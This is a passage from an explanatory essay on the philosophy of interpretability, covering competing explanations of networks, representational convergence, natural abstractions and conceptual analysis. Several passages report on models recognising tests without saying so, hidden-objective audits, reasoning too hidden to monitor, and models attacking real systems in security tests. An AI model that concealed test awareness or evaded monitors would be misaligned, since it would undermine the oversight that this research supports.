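| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One explanation is that the network counts the 1s (h₁), checks whether both inputs are 1 (h₂), and subtracts 2 from the count if they are. Another is that it checks, without counting, whether at least one input is 1 (h₁ − h₂) and whether both are (h₂), and outputs 1 if only the first is true.

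Both explanations correctly predict the results of interventions. We can test the second by taking the value of "at least one" from the run where both inputs are 0 and putting it into the run where both are 1. The explanation predicts "no", and the network outputs 0 − 1 = −1, which also means "no" if we read only outputs above 0.5 as "yes". Its predictions are also correct for every other swap. The first explanation's predictions are correct because its two variables are the two hidden units. It commits the network to the numbers 0, 1 and 2, whereas the second commits it only to true and false.

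These can fairly be seen as two descriptions of the same calculation, much as a position can be given in miles or kilometres, and for many purposes the choice between them makes no difference. It does matter for identifying a model's ontological commitments, because the tests should have settled whether the model counts. Méloux and colleagues consider a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to support accurate predictions and successful interventions. If understanding requires a unique explanation, they suggest, the field needs stricter criteria, and they point to a framework that checks each explanation against several complementary criteria.

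The networks were tiny and their tasks simple, so these results don't show how many explanations a large model would allow. More varied data could rule out some explanations, but a larger network has many more parts that could match one.

### Causal tests without restrictions

The two-unit example used only linear maps, since h₁ − h₂ is a weighted sum of the activations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers may use any map, then under reasonable assumptions any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm. Passing the causal test is then no evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

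A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm itself, even if the network does not. As long as different inputs produce different activations, such a map can recover the input from the activations, calculate the algorithm's variables from it, and arrange them so that swaps have the predicted effect. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on language models with random weights. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The models could not do the task, but with complex enough maps they reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent for an algorithm that solves it.

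Sutter and colleagues call the result the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that features are linear, and may reject a correct explanation if the network encodes its variables non-linearly. If they allow more complex maps, they have no principled way to decide how much complexity is too much. Causal tests therefore provide evidence about what a network represents only under an assumption about how networks store information.

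Linear maps have an independent justification as a starting point. A network's next layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a linear map recovers what that layer can use immediately. A linear explanation that passes the tests on a trained network but fails on a random one is also informative, because it could have failed on both. But layers also apply non-linear functions, and a network could use several of them to extract a variable that no linear map would find.

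### What a valid explanation requires

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set out four criteria for a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability.

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as search tools or a method for choosing among outputs.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers only to real entities. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" describes a chain of causes, but it fails because there is no aether.
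- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces the steps from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" refers to something real but gives no such steps.
- It is falsifiable, so that evidence could show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two ways for an explanation to match a network. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations at each layer. An explanation of the evolved skull network would be behaviourally faithful to the network trained by gradient descent, because both draw the same picture, but it would not be explanatorily faithful to it.

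The ontic criterion is the hardest to apply, because nobody can check directly whether a feature is real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi answer with a version of the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific realism. Scientific theories predict new cases remarkably accurately, which would be a miracle if the theories were badly wrong. They are therefore probably close to the truth, and the entities they describe probably exist.

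Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the argument twice, first to neural networks and then to researchers' explanations of them. Networks also predict new cases remarkably well, which would be miraculous if their internal states did not correspond at least roughly to things in the world. They conclude that there are real representations to find. Similarly, if an explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations pass Harding's tests for representation, this would be a strange coincidence unless the explanation were roughly what the network does. They consider an account of how a small network does modular arithmetic to be one successful example. They concede that other explanations do less well layer by layer, and noticeably change a model's performance when researchers substitute them for part of its computation.

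The first step is open to doubt. Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer predicted very well but showed no sign of representing forces, so we can't infer from a network's success which entities it represents. Scientists have also made excellent predictions with theories that included things that don't exist. For example, the wave theory of light correctly predicted a bright spot in the middle of a disc's shadow in the 19th century, though its supporters thought the waves travelled through the aether.

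The second step is more persuasive, because predicting every layer is much harder than predicting only the output. But both explanations of the two-unit network predict its hidden activations exactly. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of its learned structure. This is hard to reconcile with Méloux and colleagues' results unless explanations that differ only in their choice of variables count as the same explanation. If they do, the argument supports realism about the structure of the computation more than about any particular list of features.

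People may also be unable to understand some features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for categories that a network needs but nobody could translate into human ones. They think the field depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant, which they conjecture but don't argue for. Researchers who name features after training are especially likely to overlook alien concepts, because a feature with no obvious description looks the same as one that means nothing.

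Many interpretability researchers accept that their basic concepts are unsettled. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the conceptual foundations of feature-finding methods among the field's unsolved problems, and its 29 authors include staff of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Williams and colleagues go further in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), arguing that philosophers should be ongoing partners in the research, helping to clarify its concepts and assess its methods, instead of commenting on the results afterwards.

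### How developers use interpretability

AI companies have also used these methods for less ambitious purposes. *Auditing hidden objectives* describes a 2025 exercise in which Anthropic deliberately trained a model with a hidden objective and had four teams try to discover it. The teams' techniques included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and behavioural tests. Three teams succeeded. The fourth could only talk to the model, without access to its internals or training data. This suggests that behaviour alone was a poor guide to the objective, but it does not show how much the autoencoders contributed, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

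By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the team says it now picks problems that matter for safety and measures its progress on them. Nanda's talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* gives an example from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model sometimes recognised that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour less informative. Researchers didn't need a full account of how this recognition worked to suppress it. They could do so by steering, which adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations.

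Anthropic has since developed tools that describe activations in ordinary language instead of as a list of feature strengths (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). One copy of the language model turns an activation vector into a description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the rebuilt vector as close to the original as possible.

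During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with other methods, including different interpretability techniques and changes to the prompts. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data.

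This design no longer requires each feature to be a single direction, but it adds the assumption that words can express whatever matters in the activations. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. If the first copy wrote "frog" whenever the activations encoded a pond, and the second copy learned to read "frog" as "pond", they would reconstruct the activations just as well. Both copies start from a model that already uses English, which makes such a private code less likely, and the descriptions became more informative during training in all three models tested. Still, each surprising description needs separate confirmation.

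The linear assumption also remains in use. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads concepts from a model's middle layers by estimating how small changes to the activations there would affect its output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary results from an improved version that groups similar activations, estimates the effects separately for each group, and gives little weight to groups that produce poor readings. The new version identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but it still uses a single linear map for each layer.

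On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction similar to Google DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team used to aim to understand fully how networks work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

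One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the testing and safety report in which Anthropic found the model much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. OpenAI likewise reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now uses tools that turn activations into text as the basis for monitors it runs in production, although the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

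Monitors, such as probes that warn of harmful behaviour, only need to be accurate. But Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, such as its models' attacks on real computer systems during security tests. According to Lindsey, these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. A model might have mistaken a real company's network for a simulation, or it might have registered the signs that the network was real and disregarded them. Investigators need to know which explanation is true, even if both predict the same attack.

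## Whether capable models arrive at the same categories

Checking each model's categories separately would matter less if all good models ended up with the same ones. If doing well on enough tasks pushed any model towards the world's real structure, improving a model's performance would also improve its ontology, and agreement between two independently trained models would suggest that both were right. Philosophers of science have long argued about whether such a structure exists, and machine learning researchers have recently looked for signs of it in networks' activations.

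### Structure discovered or imposed

Structural realism is the view that structures exist in nature independently of us and that science discovers them. The philosopher John Worrall used it to explain how the wave theory of light could succeed even though it assumed an aether that does not exist. Physicists abandoned the aether but kept Augustin Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects. On Worrall's view, Fresnel was wrong about what light is but right about the structure of its behaviour. Structural idealism is the opposing view that people construct structures and impose them on experience to organise it and make predictions.

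Culcu points out that if networks discover real patterns, different architectures should converge on them. But convergence would not prove that the patterns are real, since networks could also converge because engineers build them in similar ways and train them on the same websites.

To find out which view machine learning researchers implicitly hold, Culcu put papers through a decision tree:

1. Does the paper treat neurons and features as mere nodes in a web of relations? If so, it counts as eliminative structuralism, the view that only structures exist.
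2. If not, does it treat structure as imposed? Words such as "construct" and "design" suggest that it does, and the paper then counts as structural idealism. Words such as "uncover" and "reveal" suggest discovery.
3. If structure is discovered, is it an empirical pattern in particular data or an abstract mathematical object? The first answer gives structural realism and the second non-eliminative structuralism.

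Three of the five papers came out as idealist, one as eliminative and one as non-eliminative. None came out as realist.

This is thin evidence about the field. One person did all the coding, and chose the five papers from an initial 27 partly because a single researcher could follow them. Two of the five are surveys of methods for explaining models, and another is Hooker and Hooker's essay on realism, whose philosophy is explicit. The one classification that Culcu explains in detail is also doubtful. It rests partly on Zachary Lipton's statement that interpretations should serve objectives we find hard to state formally, which is about the purpose of explanations and which a realist could accept. The sample also includes no paper arguing that networks converge, although the best-known one is openly sympathetic to realism.

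### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data, with different objectives, are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows on a wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and the events that produced them are the world outside.

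Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible representations. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, which should stop a large network from finding an elaborate one of its own.

The first reason applies only to general-purpose models, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Vafa and colleagues' orbit transformer had a single task and could do it without representing forces. The third reason has a small-scale counterexample. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network to produce an image of a skull, and its internal structure was tangled even though a tidy network for the same image existed.

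There is also a mathematical argument, which concerns an idealised world made of separate events. It uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than they would by chance:

PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

If frogs appear in 1 per cent of scenes, ponds in 2 per cent, and both together in 0.5 per cent, the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of frogs and ponds is log(0.005 / (0.01 × 0.02)) = log 25, or about 3.2. Some networks learn by distinguishing pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. Huh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the best such network represents any two observations as vectors whose dot product equals the observations' PMI plus a constant. If every event produces exactly one picture and one caption, and no two events share either, any two pictures have the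 same PMI as their captions. A vision network and a language network would therefore learn the same similarities.

Real pictures and captions do not match events one to one. Different events can produce the same photograph, and many photographs fit the caption "a dog". Huh and colleagues add that words may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and that no picture easily conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest that the information shared by two models' inputs limits how closely the models can agree.

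### Measuring agreement between two models

Representational alignment is how similarly two models arrange the same inputs in their activation spaces. The spaces can have different numbers of dimensions, because researchers compare only the relations among inputs. Huh and colleagues mainly measured alignment by neighbour overlap. For each input, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the fraction that the two models had in common, then averaged this fraction over all inputs.

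Suppose two models each place five animals along a line, and k is 2:

| Animal | Position in model A | Nearest two in A | Position in model B | Nearest two in B | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newt | 0 | frog, duck | 0 | frog, duck | 1 |
| Frog | 1 | newt, duck | 1 | newt, duck | 1 |
| Duck | 3 | frog, newt | 5 | cow, horse | 0 |
| Cow | 7 | horse, duck | 7 | horse, duck | 1 |
| Horse | 8 | cow, duck | 8 | cow, duck | 1 |

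The average overlap is 0.8. Model A groups the duck with the pond animals and model B groups it with the farm animals, which is a small ontological disagreement. With only four other animals to choose from, two random lists would overlap by 0.5 on average, so 0.8 is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks.

Other measures use all the distances at once. The most common, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the two models' complete tables of similarities and also has a maximum of 1. For these five animals it is 0.94, because moving one duck hardly changes the overall layout.

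Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that could do more tasks were more alike. They then gave vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, gave language models the captions, and compared each picture's 10 nearest neighbours with those of its caption. Better language models shared more neighbours with the vision models. The highest overlap was only 0.16, though chance would give about 0.01, and they leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is noise or a real difference.

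### Similarity that comes from size

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons, unrelated to what the models have learned, why larger models can look more alike.

Layer width can inflate CKA scores. In a space with many dimensions, random points are all about the same distance apart. Two unrelated wide models can therefore both produce a similarity table in which each input resembles itself and is about equally unlike everything else, and CKA will rate these tables as similar. With 1,024 inputs and two layers that each have 100 effective dimensions, the average CKA after randomly re-pairing the inputs is 100/1,023, or about 0.1. With 500 effective dimensions, it is about 0.49. Width barely affects neighbour overlap, whose chance level is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n inputs.

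The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. Researchers seldom know which pairs to choose, so they usually try them all and report the best score, which will be higher by chance when there are more pairs. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling. They pair each picture with a random caption, calculate the score again, and repeat this many times. If they originally reported the best of all layer pairs, they search for the best pair after every shuffle too. The score τ that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

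calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

For example, a small model with a raw score s of 0.60 and a τ of 0.50 gets 0.20, while a larger model with a raw score of 0.70 and a τ of 0.65 gets only 0.14. The larger model's raw score is higher only because chance contributes more to it.

Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ranking by ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations increasingly matched in which inputs were neighbours but not in how close those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on local neighbourhoods. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since matching every distance would also mean matching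 neighbours.

### Cars by pose and cars by make

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 inputs are the nearest 1 per cent of the collection, which is not very local, and in a small collection even an input's nearest neighbour may be only loosely related to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with far more pictures and captions. When the collection grew to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection as it grew, agreement between vision and language models stayed about the same.

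The models therefore share broad categories but divide them up differently. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might choose another car in the same pose, while the language model chooses a caption about the same make. Both choices are sensible. Koepke and colleagues compare them to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's *Umwelt*, the world as one kind of animal perceives it.

Missing information explains only some of the difference. When Koepke and colleagues wrote longer captions for ImageNet pictures, agreement rose at first but levelled off at 100 to 250 words, still well below the agreement between two models of the same kind. Six language models from different families agreed very closely about the finer arrangement within each ImageNet class, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. Models that learn from the same kind of data clearly converge, but this does not show which arrangement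 a model must have to represent cars correctly.

The trend towards agreement has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the newer ones did not follow the older models' trend when ranked by science, knowledge or reasoning benchmarks. The trend continued only partly when they ranked models by two measures closer to ordinary text prediction.

### From all distances to a few neighbours

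The disagreement partly concerns what convergence means. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arrange the possible tests in a lattice, a partial ordering by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes it would also pass the other. Some of the main levels, from strongest to weakest, are:

| What the two models must share | Where it comes in |
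|---|---|
| Every distance | The claim that Huh and colleagues make for their idealised learners |
| Every distance, apart from overall scale | CKA depends on this information |
| The order of all distances, from shortest to longest | A stretched or squeezed version of the same layout would pass |
| Each input's k nearest neighbours | The main evidence of Huh and colleagues, and what survives calibration |

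"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" claims that models are converging on a shared representation of reality, but its evidence mainly concerns whether they agree on which items are nearest neighbours. Two models could agree on every item's neighbours and still place the groups of neighbours quite differently.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) compares minimum spanning trees and interprets the links they share as global structure. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that joins all the inputs with the least total length. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour. On their models, the test therefore mostly measured the same thing as neighbour overlap with k = 1.

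Shi and colleagues also dispute the evidence against global convergence. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85 when they calibrated the best score over all layers, as Gröger and colleagues had done. The layers with the most effective dimensions set the chance level for the whole search, and this level rose faster than the score as model size increased. At a single fixed layer, calibration did not reverse the trend in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

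Their results also give reason for caution about every trend of this kind. Huh and colleagues clip extreme activations before comparing models. At the middle layers of the BLOOMZ family, CKA and neighbour overlap both rose with model size when activations were clipped (correlations of 0.70 and 0.84), but fell when they were not (−1.00 and −0.92). LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so a few models can decide the result. The safest finding, because it depends least on such choices, is that vision and language models share coarse categories well beyond chance.

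### Where the agreement comes from

Models can agree because of how people train them. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of small linear networks to compress their inputs and rebuild them. Like the rotations in the skull experiment, stretching the compressed version leaves the output unchanged if the next layer's weights undo it, but it also changes the distances between inputs. Without a further constraint, none of the 48 pairs of runs came to agree on neighbours or distances, however many training examples they had. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards. The data came from the same source in both cases. Larger image networks were less sensitive to weight decay, and all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours even without it, contrary to Shi and colleagues' prediction.

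Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that models share structure but explain it differently. They separate five claims: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the shared structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They defend the first, reject the last and take no position on the others. Part of their evidence is that researchers have matched vision and language models without paired examples. On CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten classes, one such method put 51.1 per cent of pictures in the right class, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

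Their simplest argument against the Platonic reading is that models agree even about dragons, which don't exist. The English word "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in a language model, the Portuguese word is close to "serpente" and "monstro", and pictures of dragons are close to pictures of snakes and monsters. The models also agree on words such as "hot", which may describe our sensations more than the world. If someone holds one hand in cold water and the other in warm water, then puts both in a lukewarm bowl, the water will feel hot to the first hand and cold to the second.

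They also use Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". In their version, something is grue if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue. "Grue" sounds artificial because its definition has two parts, but a speaker who started with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a two-part definition for "green". If all our models group things by colour, they may share our starting point even if it doesn't match the categories in nature.

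Ramidi and Scharp suggest that models arrive at the same categories because people made the data. Things that occur together in our experience also occur together in our sentences and photographs, and networks learn these patterns. Cameras record roughly the wavelengths human eyes see, from about 380 to 780 nanometres, and photographers usually stand at human height. A flying species that saw other wavelengths might produce data with a different structure.

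These arguments are stronger against the claim about fundamental reality than against Huh and colleagues' more modest wording, since a statistical model of the events that produce our data could include the writing of stories about dragons. Both papers explain agreement between models by patterns of co-occurrence, but they differ over whether those patterns belong to the world or to the world as people experience and record it. Comparing models trained on human data cannot settle this, because the data all comes from the same source. Ramidi and Scharp propose building simulated worlds with a known structure and checking whether separately trained models recover it.

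### What agreement leaves undecided

Landau and Keren object more generally that alignment cannot determine what a model's states are about. Alignment scores compare patterns of similarity, and the disjunction problem arises for patterns as much as for single states.

Suppose that one network groups the photographs of frogs by ponds and horses in fields according to animal, and another groups them according to scenery. The two groupings coincide in this collection, so the networks could have identical neighbour lists and an overlap of 1. Their commitments would still differ, and only the first network would classify a frog in a field as a frog. The objection is therefore correct for any single collection of inputs.

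This objection is weaker when models agree across varied collections. Adding photographs of frogs in fields would make the two networks' neighbour lists differ. If models trained on photographs with quite different backgrounds still agreed, scenery would be a poor explanation for their agreement. Alignment can therefore rule out some accounts of what a state represents, as new examples did for the probes that seemed to detect truth.

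Even if models agreed perfectly on every input, relations alone would not determine which particular things a structure describes. In Patel and Pavlick's rotated colours, for example, the relations stayed intact while every name was wrong. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar problem for Bertrand Russell's structural realism in 1928. He pointed out that any collection with enough members can have a given structure if we can choose the relations freely.

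Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues as technical support, but that work concerns a different problem. Landau and Keren describe it as showing that larger models have more accidental correlations with "target properties", and that what remains once these are removed is local and "task-relevant". Gröger and colleagues compared models with each other, not with properties of the world, and did not test whether the shared neighbourhoods mattered for any task. Shuffling can remove accidental similarity, but not the ambiguity between frogs and ponds, which is greatest when the two are perfectly correlated.

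Landau and Keren recommend studying what a state does in the model and which later parts use it. This would add causal evidence, which alignment scores lack, but it would not always yield a single answer, as with the frogs and ponds.

### Natural abstractions

The question matters in practice for AI alignment, here meaning getting AI systems to do what people intend, because people state their intentions in human categories that a model may not use.

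John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has proposed that many of our categories are natural ones that other capable systems will also find. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview on the AXRP podcast, he treats abstraction as depending mainly on how the world is organised, with some parts interacting a great deal with one another and little with the rest. For instance, a distant observer of a gas can learn its temperature and pressure but not the path of each molecule. Anyone who wants to predict the gas from outside therefore has a reason to use those two quantities, whatever their other interests. Wentworth hopes to show that training, like evolution, selects systems whose internal organisation reflects such abstractions.

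One of his examples is the bacterium *E. coli*, which finds sugar using molecules on its surface. When the concentration of sugar rises, the signal that these molecules pass into the cell changes. If the concentration then stays high, the signal returns to its usual level. Evolution has produced an internal state that corresponds to something outside the cell, but the state tracks whether sugar is increasing, which is all the bacterium needs to decide whether to keep swimming. A chemist measuring the sugar would want its concentration instead.

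Another of Wentworth's examples shows how arguments from selection can go wrong. Certain theorems seem to imply that if nobody can extract free money from a trading system, the system must act as if it maximised a single measure of value. Nobody can extract free money from an ideal financial market, yet no such measure exists for it. Wentworth explains that the theorems rely on an unstated assumption that a system's preferences do not depend on how it reached its present state, whereas a market's prices depend on which traders have become rich along the way. An argument that training must produce natural abstractions could contain a similar hidden assumption.

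### Translating human categories

An ontology mismatch is a difference between a model's categories and ours. Some mismatches are harmless. Othello-GPT represented pieces as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert one into the other. Other mismatches lose information. The models Vafa and colleagues tested tended to extrapolate as if boards with the same legal moves were the same, but the legal moves alone don't determine where all the pieces are.

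A third difficulty is that the human category may not have clear boundaries. Suppose a company instructs a system never to make customers angry, and the system predicts customers' behavior from a dozen dimensions of facial expression. Someone must decide which combinations count as anger. If anger is not a single kind of state, the word's meaning may not determine whether an unfamiliar combination counts, however well we understand the model.

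If engineers trained a translator on cases that people have already judged, two different translators would fit those cases equally well. One would report what the model's internal states imply about the customer, and the other would predict what a human judge would say. They would differ when the judge is mistaken and the model is not, which is when the translation would be most useful. Alignment researchers call getting the first kind of answer "eliciting latent knowledge".

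If Wentworth is right, this work becomes easier, because a natural category would already have a counterpart inside the model and engineers would have to find it rather than construct it. Critics on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where alignment researchers discuss their work, doubt that engineers can rely on this.

A model may not have a coherent ontology to translate. It might instead use many separate rules of thumb that together produce good answers. The skull network trained by gradient descent shows that this is possible, at least for small networks, because nobody has found a part of it that corresponds to the mouth. Othello-GPT is evidence against the broader claim that models in general lack a coherent ontology, since researchers could edit its representation of the board and predict its next moves. A large model may well contain both coherent representations and separate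 rules of thumb.

The other doubt is whether such an ontology would be universal. Which information matters at a distance depends on what an observer can detect and wants to predict, as with the bacterium. In the comparisons, vision and language models share broad categories such as cars and animals, which supports a limited version of Wentworth's view. Below that level, the models group things according to the data they learned from, which supports the critics. Instructions about harm or consent often depend on fine distinctions. Two models might group all the ordinary examples of consent as we do and still disagree with us about whether a patient who nods while half asleep has consented.

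## Conceptual analysis as a form of evaluation

Probes and sparse autoencoders both depend on assumptions that researchers make about categories. Conceptual analysis examines such assumptions directly. The analyst works out what must exist, or be distinct, for a system's labels, data format, objective or code to make sense. She also asks what the system cannot represent as a result. She can do most of this before anyone has trained a model, because it requires no test results.

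### Critics of hand-written programs

Critics first examined programs whose facts and rules people had written by hand. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that their designers made an "ontological assumption" that the world can be exhaustively analysed into facts that hold regardless of context. A programmer can, for example, describe a chair by its legs, seat and back, but people can also use a tree stump as a chair, and they can't sit on a doll's-house chair. Whether something is a chair depends on how bodies bend, on tables and on habits of sitting, so the programmer has to add facts about those too. The program then needs further facts to determine which facts are relevant in a given situation, and these raise the same problem.

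In *On the Origin of Objects* (1996), the philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith asked the more basic question of how a system comes to treat part of the world as an object at all. A weather map may show one storm or two, depending on where the forecaster draws the boundaries. Smith used the word "registration" for taking the world to contain certain things. He objected that programmers usually do this in advance and give the program a world already divided into objects.

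*Ontologies in Design* (Haghighi, Landay and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1997 essay by the AI researcher Philip Agre on "critical technical practice", which means examining a field's assumptions while continuing to build things in it. Agre found that other AI researchers would take a criticism of their concept of planning seriously only from someone who built a rival system with a different formal concept. Anyone who questioned the need for a formal concept at all seemed to them to prefer vagueness. Agre and David Chapman had built such a rival system, Pengi, in 1987. It played a video game by representing things by their role in what the player was doing, such as "the block I'm pushing", rather than using a map of numbered objects. Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" are similar categories, although nobody designed them.

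### What learning changed

Much of this criticism does not apply to learned models. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a vision network that learned to detect windows, wheels and car bodies while learning to recognise cars, without being given a list of facts about them. Transformers also partly avoid Dreyfus's regress, because their attention mechanism gives a word different activations depending on the words around it, without anyone having to write rules about which contexts matter. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Smith treated the success of neural networks as evidence that the world does not come in the neat units that early AI had assumed.

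The criticism still applies to the parts that people choose. Šekrst and Skansi (2022) argue in *Machine learning and essentialism* that people put the categories into the targets in supervised learning, so an accurate cat classifier is no evidence that cats share an essence.

The loss function is another such choice. Suppose half of all drivers pass a fallen branch one metre to the left of its centre, and half pass it one metre to the right. A network has to predict a single position and minimise the squared error. If it always predicts one metre to the right, it is correct half the time and two metres out the other half, for an average squared error of 2. If it always predicts the centre, it is one metre out every time, for an average of 1, so training teaches it to steer into the branch.

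*The Metaphysics We Train* makes the same point about squared error, which treats varied possibilities as departures from one central value. It compares this to Heidegger's idea of levelling down, the reduction of different ways of living to an average. The paper describes itself as interpretive and claims no empirical proof, but the arithmetic of squared error holds whether or not one accepts the comparison. An engineer who notices this commitment can remove it by using a network that predicts several possible outcomes with a probability for each, an option the paper also mentions.

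### A tree and a human being

Haghighi and colleagues apply conceptual analysis to chatbots and distinguish it from the study of bias. If a model draws every tree in an English meadow, it leaves out other landscapes, which is a matter of bias. Conceptual analysis concerns what a tree is, such as whether it includes its roots or the fungi that exchange nutrients with them.

Haghighi and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree in four ways: plainly, after saying that the user was from Iran, in Persian, and after stating that everything in the world is connected. The pictures stayed very similar when the model was steered towards an Iranian style, with symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk and no visible roots. The researchers argue that changing the underlying idea of a tree, as the fourth prompt tries to do, can reveal other things.

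Four pictures can illustrate the point but don't test it. Roots are underground, so a picture may leave them out simply because drawings and photographs usually do. Someone could test this explanation by asking the model for a cutaway view of a wood and checking whether it joins the trees below the surface.

The researchers also asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Copilot and Bard 14 questions, once each. Asked what a human is, GPT-4 and Bard arranged their answers under headings such as biology and culture. Every answer still started from the idea of a separate biological individual. Bard described humans as interconnected beings only when explicitly asked to consider non-Western views. The chatbots tended to present Western schools of thought one by one, without a regional label, but grouped others as "Indigenous ontologies" or "African ontologies".

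These models are several generations old, and one answer per question is weak evidence of how consistent they are. The most useful finding is that Bard could produce the alternative view but did not by default. Adding more varied training data would not necessarily change that.

### The parts of a simulated person

Haghighi and colleagues then analysed Generative Agents, a program in which a language model controls 25 characters in a simulated world. Its designers published the code, so the analysis could cover the design as well as the output.

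| Part | What it does | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Describes an agent's name, job, traits and relationships in one paragraph | These are what matter about a person, and later events do not revise them |
| Memory stream | Records the agent's experiences | Memory belongs to one individual, and only waking events count |
| Retrieval | Selects memories by recency, importance and relevance | The language model can judge what is important to anyone |
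| Reflection | Summarises memories two or three times a day, when their total importance passes a limit | Reflecting means condensing information, and each person does it alone |
| Planning | Divides the day into five-hour blocks, then hours, then 5 to 15 minutes | People plan ahead and live by the clock |
| Surroundings | Gives each object a status that users can edit | A kitchen is the same kind of thing for everyone, all year round |

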